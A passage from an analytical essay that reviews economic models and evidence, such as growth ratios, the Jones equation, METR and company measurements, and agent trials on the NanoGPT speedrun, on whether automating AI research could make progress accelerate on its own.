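(1/S)(dS/dt) = constant × S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates through taste alone if *m* is larger than β, so m/β has the same role as *r*. Since *S* is measured by training, *m* includes the conversion that Davidson and Houlden make with their factor of 2. In these units, their median assumptions would correspond to a numerator of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, although their numerator covers all thinking work, not only taste.

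With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, *m* has a 38% chance of exceeding β. This is lower than Davidson and Houlden's 58%, but the two figures measure different things, since the 38% excludes any help from better coding or more computing power. Progress can be fast without a runaway acceleration. In Lifland's median run, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in five years.

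Taste is harder to measure than efficiency. One argument for a high *m*, from a discussion between Greenblatt and Davidson, is that the best human researchers may have ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, even though their brains are almost the same. Small changes in a mind might therefore improve taste enormously. This suggests that taste could rise well above human level, but it doesn't show how quickly AI would get there, which is what *m* measures. By the project's own account, only some of its parameters rest on data, and the others are intuitive guesses.

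Other forecasters also draw their parameters from assumed ranges. Most of the 40 sample runs in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. Software improves very fast in the runs, but more slowly than exponentially.

Lifland adjusts the output of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* as well as its inputs. With his parameters, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding, and he raises this to 60%. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments, which would raise the return to thinking work above anything in the historical record.

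## Estimates based on the growth of frontier AI companies

Measuring returns at the companies that already use AI to do AI research would let forecasters rely less on judgement. Cunningham and colleagues tried this in September 2026, using public data on the companies' staff, chips and models. They asked whether there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

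### The 15% threshold

Their condition is a product of three quantities:

r × u × c > 1

Here *r* is the return to research effort, *c* is how strongly AI capabilities respond to better software, and *u* is how strongly research effort responds to better capabilities. They set *r* to ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 because they assume software efficiency, company staff and AI chips all grow about threefold a year.

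They use their figure of 6.5 for *c*, so doubling either training compute or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They have almost no direct evidence on *u*, so they calculate how large it would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

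When *r* is 1, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress so much harder that it takes twice the research effort to keep software improving at the same percentage rate. Each doubling of efficiency also adds 4.5 points to the index. At the threshold value of *u*, those points double research effort, which is exactly enough to maintain that rate.

The actual value seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a doubling of software would raise research effort by only 48%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no self-sustaining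 acceleration was under way in this period.

They call the calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect *u* to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points might not show such a rise. If the first 12 points had made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last four had contributed the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent value of *u* would be about 25%, well above the threshold.

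### Changing the growth rates

The estimate of 1 for *r* depends on two growth rates, and published estimates of both vary widely. The table's software growth rates are for small training runs (1.5-fold), the largest runs (2.5-fold), pretraining (threefold) and all of training (tenfold). The thresholds are the values of *u* at which the product reaches 1, with *c* held at 6.5.

| Software gain per year | *r* if inputs double yearly | Threshold | *r* if inputs triple yearly | Threshold |
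|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 26% | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 12% | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 10% | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 5% | 2.10 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues list all four software rates in their survey of the evidence. If they had used Anson Ho's tenfold rate and kept everything else the same, the threshold would have been about 7%, below their estimate of 9%, and they would have reached the opposite conclusion. If inputs double each year, a 3.5-fold software gain would be enough to bring the threshold to about their estimate.

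However, the tenfold rate doesn't fit well with a *c* of 6.5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's published scores, reports that the company's models gained about 15.5 points a year on its own version of the index until late 2025. Training compute across the industry has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 6.5 points for each unit of the logarithm, 4.5-fold growth in compute accounts for 9.8 points a year. The remaining 5.7 points imply that software improved about 2.4-fold a year. If software had improved tenfold a year, the models should have gained nearly 25 points a year.

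Matching the scores with the tenfold rate therefore requires lowering *c* to about 4.1. That raises the threshold from 7% to 12% when inputs triple each year, which restores the original conclusion. When inputs double each year, the threshold is still only about 7%. This check assumes that Anthropic's training compute grew about as fast as the industry's and that its version of the index has the same scale as Epoch AI's.

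If the efficiency gains from new methods depend on the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then better software and more compute do not affect capabilities equally. In that case, the 6.5 figure measures only the effect of compute, and nobody has measured the effect of software separately.

### How much research a point is worth

The fourfold figure describes how productive staff feel, while *u* should describe total research effort, including experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that the effect on research is smaller than the effect on human tasks, but don't quantify the difference. If labour has a weight of one third, in line with its estimated share of research spending, making everyone four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6. That is about 3% a point, below every threshold in the table above. The choice of growth rate reverses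 the conclusion only if one accepts the staff's answers as accurate and treats labour as the whole of research.

Other evidence also points to a value below 9%. The table spreads each gain over the same 16 points.

| Evidence | Gain | Per point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey, as reported | 4-fold | 9% |
| The same, with labour as a third of research input | 1.6-fold | 3% |
| Survey of technical workers, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5-fold | 3% |
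| Anthropic's code output, converted to productivity | 2-fold | 4% |

In the survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 a year later. They thought AI made them work three times as fast, so they regarded some of the extra output as less valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey by the company for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

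Anthropic's records of code don't rely on self-assessment, but they can't show whether a line written with AI is worth as much as one written without it. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding had contributed a third of research output and everything else stayed the same, eight times as much code would double that output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. METR (2026) uses a more general formula, in which researchers can shift their time towards the work that AI speeds up most, and estimates that researchers' productivity rose somewhat more than twofold.

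Another way to estimate *u* is from research budgets. If a one-point better model is worth as much as having γ percent more copies of the old one, *u* is γ multiplied by AI's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 15 to 30 from a 2023 study of how far extra computation when a model is used can replace extra training. If AI labour takes 10% of a company's research budget, *u* is only 1.5% to 3%. For *u* to reach the 15% threshold, AI labour would have to take about half the budget at the higher γ and slightly more than all of it at the lower γ.

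The value of γ is out of date and combines results from two studies of different models and tasks, so these shares are very approximate. But under the formula, *u* should rise as a company moves money from people to AI, because each improvement in AI then affects more of its research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much its research organisation used AI agents up to mid-August 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. For every eight-hour day that humans worked, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. Until June, agents had run for less total time than humans worked.

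These figures don't mean that OpenAI has four times as many researchers. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

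Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that requires AI systems to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score 15 months later. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models released in 2025 made the better decision in 50% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64%. This is progress in an ability that had seemed distinctively human, but the percentage of cases in which a model made the better decision can't be converted into a value for *u*.

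### Why a 100-fold rise breaks the method

Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their measure of input growth because they think its share of spending was probably still low. This omission is harder to defend now that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding has risen 100-fold within six months.

Balanced growth requires every input to grow at a steady rate, but a share that has risen 100-fold cannot keep growing at that rate for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. If the share went from 0.1% to 10%, another six months of the same growth would take it to 1,000%.

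An example shows how badly the growth-ratio method can fail in such a period. Suppose that AI's share of research *spending* rises 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%, and that staff and total computing power keep growing threefold a year. In continuous terms, threefold growth is a rate of 1.1 a year, and the rise in the share adds another 9.2 to the growth of AI labour. Total research effort then grows at

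g_R = 1.1 + 9.2 × AI's share of spending

This rate is 1.11 when the share is 0.1% and 2.02 when it is 10%. If software still improves threefold a year, the growth ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.54 within six months, even though research hasn't become any harder. Under the research equation, software's growth rate would eventually respond, but only gradually. With λ and β both at 0.5, it would at first rise by about 46% a year.

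In the budget formula, *u* is proportional to AI's share of spending, so a 100-fold rise in that share would also raise *u* 100-fold. The average of *u* over the previous year and a half would then be a poor estimate of its current value.

Using 100 times as much computation for AI coding also does not amount to doing 100 times as much AI research. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. Later models may go further.

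### The acceleration at Anthropic

Two months later, a few people gained access to much better data. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup.

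METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

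The result may look like a refutation of Cunningham and colleagues, but their model predicts an acceleration of this kind even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Let *G* be the product r × u × c. Each point of progress leads to additional research that produces another *G* points, which lead to another *G*² points, and so on. If *G* is below 1, the series adds up to a finite total, and in balanced growth capabilities improve faster by a factor of

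1 / (1 − G)

An *r* of 0.8 corresponds to software that improves 2.4-fold a year while research inputs triple. With that *r*, a *u* of 9% and a *c* of 6.5, *G* is about 0.45, and capabilities improve 1.8 times as fast as they would without the feedback. METR measured a speedup of 1.9 times. If staff and chips stopped growing, however, progress would slow, because each round of the loop produces less than half as much as the last.

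The match is partly luck, since the 9% is probably too high and the full effect would take time to build up. METR's wider range for the true acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to a *G* between 0.23 and 0.67 if AI caused all of it. A loop whose *G* had just passed 1 could also have doubled the pace by October 2026, before growing much faster. We can't distinguish these cases from one year of acceleration while staff and chips are still growing.

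Converting the acceleration into a new value of *r* would be a mistake. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the faster gains in scores imply that software improved about 20-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Dividing that growth rate by the growth rate of inputs, which grew threefold a year, would give an *r* of about 2.8. But this calculation attributes AI's work to staff and chips, and it applies a balanced-growth formula to a growth rate that had just more than tripled. The upper end of METR's interval would imply more than 150-fold software progress a year, which suggests that the old relationship between scores and compute no longer holds.

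Staff estimates of how much AI helps them have risen even faster than the scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Compared with the fourfold gain reported in April, though, they don't show *u* rising. Going from fourfold to 12-fold is a threefold increase in half a year, which is about 14 points on the index at the new pace, so the gain is about 8% a point.

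It is also unclear how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites Anthropic's view that it would take roughly a 40-fold gain, about ten times the one observed. The essay's own guess is fivefold, and it estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of working speed, a true 12-fold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate, 2.9 times by the essay's and 2.3 times by the AI Futures Project's. All three rates are within METR's range, so METR's result doesn't show which estimate is right.

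Capabilities have also accelerated before without much help from AI researchers. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues justify the growth ratio by pointing to steady algorithmic progress, but this acceleration suggests that progress was not so steady even before 2026.

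They point out that AI could also cause a temporary spurt of progress by improving only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose a training run spends half its computation on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, but even eliminating its computation entirely would only double the run's efficiency. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop until someone improved the other process.

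### Feedback through chips and the economy

All these calculations treat the supply of chips as separate from software progress. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that speed one another up. AI that does software research can also help design chips, better chips allow more AI research, and the resulting economic growth pays for more research of every kind. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result in their model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

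A calculation with two technologies shows why even a little automation outside software can matter. Suppose that λ is 1, software has an *r* of 0.8, and chips have an *r* of 5, the value from Bloom and colleagues. Research effort in software is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. In chip research, AI has a weight of 5% and a fixed human workforce has the other 95%.

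1. When software efficiency rises by 1%, its yearly absolute gain rises by 0.75%. This falls 0.25 short of the 1% needed to keep the growth rate constant.
2. When chip performance rises by 1%, its own yearly gain rises by 0.85%, which falls 0.15 short.
3. A 1% improvement in chips also raises the yearly gain in software by 1%, and a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly gain in chips by 0.05%.
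4. Progress accelerates if the product of the two shortfalls is smaller than the product of the two cross-effects. Here 0.25 × 0.15 is 0.0375, which is less than 1 × 0.05.

Software and chips can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Under these assumptions, the *r* that software needs falls from 1 to 0.75. An estimate slightly below 1 therefore rules out an acceleration only if chips stop improving or AI contributes almost nothing to their design. Better chips usually take years to design and manufacture, so this loop would be slower than one involving only software.

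Cunningham and colleagues also give a version of the condition that includes the economic loop, which lowers the requirement further. With an *r* of 1 and a *u* of 9%, the software loop supplies 0.56 of the required total of 1. If computing power makes up two thirds of research input, the economic loop supplies the rest once each point on the index raises the money available for chips by about 4%. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, or about 7% for each point at the older pace of 15.5 points a year. But revenue also grew for other reasons, such as wider adoption, and investors still pay for much of the companies' spending. The condition also assumes companies can keep buying more chips without driving up the price.

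An acceleration of this kind need not end in the infinite growth that these equations predict. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the mathematics and does not estimate the exponents. (He defines *r* as 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but other values differ. The Stockfish exponents, for example, give an *r* of 0.82 here and 0.92 in his notation.) He argues that the usual equations leave out the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the next. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations improve AI twofold, fourfold and eightfold. Capabilities have then grown 64-fold after a year and a half and keep growing faster than any exponential, but they are finite at every date. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

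## Why past data cannot settle the value, and the experiments proposed

Better records from inside AI companies would remove some of the guesswork in these estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments could require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. But even complete records would not show what caused past progress, or whether the same causes would have as much effect once AI does the research.

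### Money follows progress

A growth ratio rests on the assumption that research effort causes progress. But progress also increases research effort, because investors and researchers move into fields that are doing well. Economists call this reverse causation.

In an extreme case, a program might improve by 20% a year thanks to ideas borrowed from other fields, while the people who work on it achieve nothing. If funders respond to this progress by expanding the research workforce by 10% a year, the growth ratio is 2. That ratio reflects the funders' response, since the true return to research is zero.

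Regressions that rely on fluctuations in past data can overestimate or underestimate λ. If a breakthrough speeds up a field and attracts researchers in the same year, the regression attributes part of the breakthrough to the newcomers, and λ comes out too high. If companies hire more people because progress is slowing, as chipmakers may have done to keep up with Moore's law, high effort coincides with disappointing progress, and λ comes out too low. Comparing progress with the previous year's effort doesn't solve the problem, because investors try to put money in before the progress arrives.

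AI agents show a similar pattern on a small scale. In 312 runs analysed in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their computing budget scored higher, even among runs of the same agent and model. The rank correlation was 0.55. But an agent may continue because its search is going well, so the correlation doesn't show that a larger budget would have helped the others.

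The usual remedy is an instrument, meaning something that changes research effort for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects and affects progress only through that effort. A lottery for research grants would qualify. In AI, the obvious candidates don't:

- Cheaper chips allow more experiments, but they also pay for larger training runs, which improve AI models directly.
- A wave of investment brings in researchers, but it comes when investors expect progress.
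- A change in visa rules might affect hiring alone. But companies use one another's ideas, so extra researchers at one company also help the companies an analyst would compare it with.

Nobody has published an estimate of *r* for AI software that uses an instrument for research effort as a whole. Whitfill and Wu came closest when they used changes in chip prices relative to wages, but they were studying whether researchers can replace computing power, and their two equations produced contradictory results.

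### Inputs that grew together

Suppose software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year. Three different explanations would fit this record perfectly. If researchers caused all the progress, *r* with computing power held fixed is 1. If experiments caused all of it, *r* is 0, and an unlimited supply of AI researchers on the same chips would change nothing. If each contributed half, *r* is 0.5.

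Ten more years of tripling would fit the competing explanations equally well, because the inputs would still be growing together. An analyst can separate the explanations only if one input grows without the other, for example during a chip shortage that doesn't affect hiring. Chan and colleagues expect the difficulty of separating them to bias estimates of *r* upwards. The US economy poses the same problem, and its 67 years of data amount to about three independent observations.

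### Conditions nobody has observed

Even a correct historical value might not apply after automation. Economists developed the Jones equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that forecasters apply it to a research workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With λ = 1, a million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in 32 seconds. With λ = 0.5, it would take them almost nine hours, which is less time than many single experiments need. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which research effort and existing software are complements. Suddenly adding many researchers can then speed up progress only to a limit until the software improves. This model is more realistic but harder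 to estimate, since no field has come near such a limit.

The extrapolation depends heavily on poorly known exponents, as a calculation by Chan and colleagues shows. Using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields (a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01), they find that progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. With the same *r* but a more realistic λ of 0.5, reaching that speed would take about 44 months.

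AI researchers would also differ from human ones in ability, and Ho and Whitfill note that we have hardly any data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart gets as much done as two. If intelligence matters a lot in research, *r* could be higher than the estimates suggest. But *r* could be lower if output should be measured by intelligence rather than efficiency, because intelligence has probably grown more slowly.

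### The proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. Cunningham and colleagues list further tests that AI companies could run.

| Proposal | What it would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vary algorithms and training data separately (Ho and Whitfill) | How much software progress comes from data | AI may also be able to improve the data |
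| Give researchers random computing budgets (Ho and Whitfill) | How much progress depends on experiments | Needs many researchers and a long time |
| Try methods from small training runs on large ones (Ho and Whitfill) | Whether cheap experiments can replace expensive ones | The last step costs as much as a frontier model |
| Give teams random amounts of staff and computing power (Cunningham and colleagues) | The effect of each, and how well one replaces the other | Expensive |
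| Use AI agents in place of the staff (Cunningham and colleagues) | The same for AI labour | Agents may find only certain kinds of improvement |
| Ask research managers what they would achieve with more of each (Cunningham and colleagues) | What managers expect | Opinions, not results |

Random allocation deals with reverse causation because a draw decides which teams get more resources, regardless of how promising their work looks. It also lets staff and computing power vary independently. Suppose that doubling a team's staff makes its progress 20% faster, and doubling its computing power makes it 40% faster. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the research equation, λ is then about 0.75 and labour's weight is about 0.35. Doubling both staff and computing power should make progress 68% faster (1.2 × 1.4). If the gain were much larger, the two would be complements.

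This still wouldn't give *r*, which also depends on β. To measure β, the teams would have to keep improving the same software until further gains became noticeably harder. At the NanoGPT speedrun's rate of about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain, doubling efficiency would cost about $170,000. Twenty teams that each achieved three doublings would need about $10 million for labour alone, and more if ideas got harder to find.

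The manager survey is far cheaper. It would collect managers' estimates of how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. But few managers have experienced any of these changes in isolation, and Greenblatt already relied partly on similar polls for his estimate of *r*.

Trials with AI agents are the most practical compromise. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that charges an agent for the data it generates, the models it trains and the evaluations it runs, and stops the agent when its budget runs out. An experimenter can change the budget and keep everything else the same. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned staff and computing power to human research teams, so the controlled evidence comes from agents.

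### AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR ran six AI models on the speedrun's 78th record, a program that trained its language model in about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 graphics processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. METR estimated that $10,000 of human labour would have gained about 4%.

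The agents mostly adjusted settings. The speedrun's maintainer judged roughly 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept, but those ideas accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. METR discarded the results of earlier runs that started from a much older record because it found signs that the agents were using later solutions from their training.

METR estimated people's hours after the fact, so the human side of the comparison is not experimental. The horizon depends heavily on this estimate. If a 1% gain took $1,000 of human labour instead of $2,500, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it took $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

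The study also can't isolate the return to AI labour, because spending on thinking and spending on experiments rose together the longer an agent worked, as they have at the companies. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The Decoder adds that METR didn't test the models released shortly before the study, such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

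### When the easy gains run out

METR's results resemble a pattern that Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, had described a few months earlier. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them, though slowly. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

h e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) e^(−px)

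where *h* is the share within the agent's reach, *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which they find apples. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for *h* and *r* for the rates, which have nothing to do with the λ and *r* of the Jones equation.)

Suppose the agent can reach only 30% of the apples but finds those ten times as fast as a human does for the same money. The agent picks more at first, but at some budget each, working alone, would pick 29%. With twice that budget, the human would pick 50% and the agent only 30%. So one agent can be worth one researcher even if two agents are worth less than two researchers.

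If this is right, no single value of *r* can describe research by agents, because an estimate from an agent's first day would be very high and one from its second week would be close to zero. The Jones equation also summarises a technology in one number, *A*, which would not capture the different prospects of two equally efficient programs. An agent would find more easy improvements in a program that only humans had worked on than in one it had already optimised.

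Progress would come in jumps, one for each new model that can make harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for runaway growth is that each doubling in the length of task agents can handle leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation. Whether this condition holds depends on how many improvements are just too hard for current agents, which nobody knows.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence consists of individual cases. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which made training about 11% faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two contributions by AI systems gained about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, had gained 21%. Their estimate of what agents could add by March 2026 varies from a week of professional work in one part of the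 essay to a month in another.

*ResearchGym* (2026) reports that agents' gains on research tasks typically levelled off after about nine hours, but links this to agents losing track of their work as their records grew longer. With better memory, the same agents might have kept improving. In METR's study, newer AI models kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending, though each doubling of spending added only about as much as the one before. The model also leaves out computing power, the help that AI gives human researchers, and the way one discovery makes others possible. It explains why early results from agents can mislead, but it can't yet be used to forecast how far agents will get.

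### More thinking with the same experiments

Forecasters want to know how much adding more AI thinking helps when computing power for experiments stays fixed. The closest test so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, to 20 AI models and 24 human experts. Each attempt could use a single graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code.

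Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time participants needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout.

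A smaller test within the study bears more directly on *r*. Jaffe and Sherburn ran one model, Claude Opus 5.0, with four amounts of thinking, and it used computing time more efficiently the more it thought. In the run with the most thinking, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as efficient in that run as at its normal maximum amount of thinking.

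Since the experimenters chose how much the model thought, reverse causation can't explain the difference. But the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. A larger trial of the same design could settle whether it did for these tasks. It still wouldn't measure β, because the design doesn't include using the improved software to make the next round of researchers better.

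Thinking can replace an experiment if a researcher can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

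### From small models to the frontier

Small experiments are likely to understate how much research depends on computing power. Two leading speedrun contestants told METR that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power in total, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at OpenAI. If extra thinking achieved little even where experiments are cheap, that would be strong evidence against a runaway acceleration on fixed hardware, whereas a large effect on a small model would be weaker evidence for one.

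It is also uncertain which improvements carry over from small models to larger ones. Muon did, and developers have since used it to train models with a trillion parameters, but methods that failed on larger models are harder to notice. Conversely, if gains grow with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also describes as possible, a method that does nothing for a small model could be very valuable for a large one.

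Small tasks usually have a clear score as well. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 solutions by AI models and found no truly new component in any of them, or in any of the human experts' solutions. The tasks therefore can't show whether AI would make a discovery like the transformer, the kind that Gundlach and colleagues credit with much of past progress.

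Repeating the trial at several scales would help with some of this. If the effect of extra thinking stayed the same as training runs grew 1,000-fold, extrapolating it to the frontier would be far more reasonable than extrapolating from a single small model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales for a similar reason. Outsiders could run the first few steps, but only a handful of companies have enough chips for the last one.
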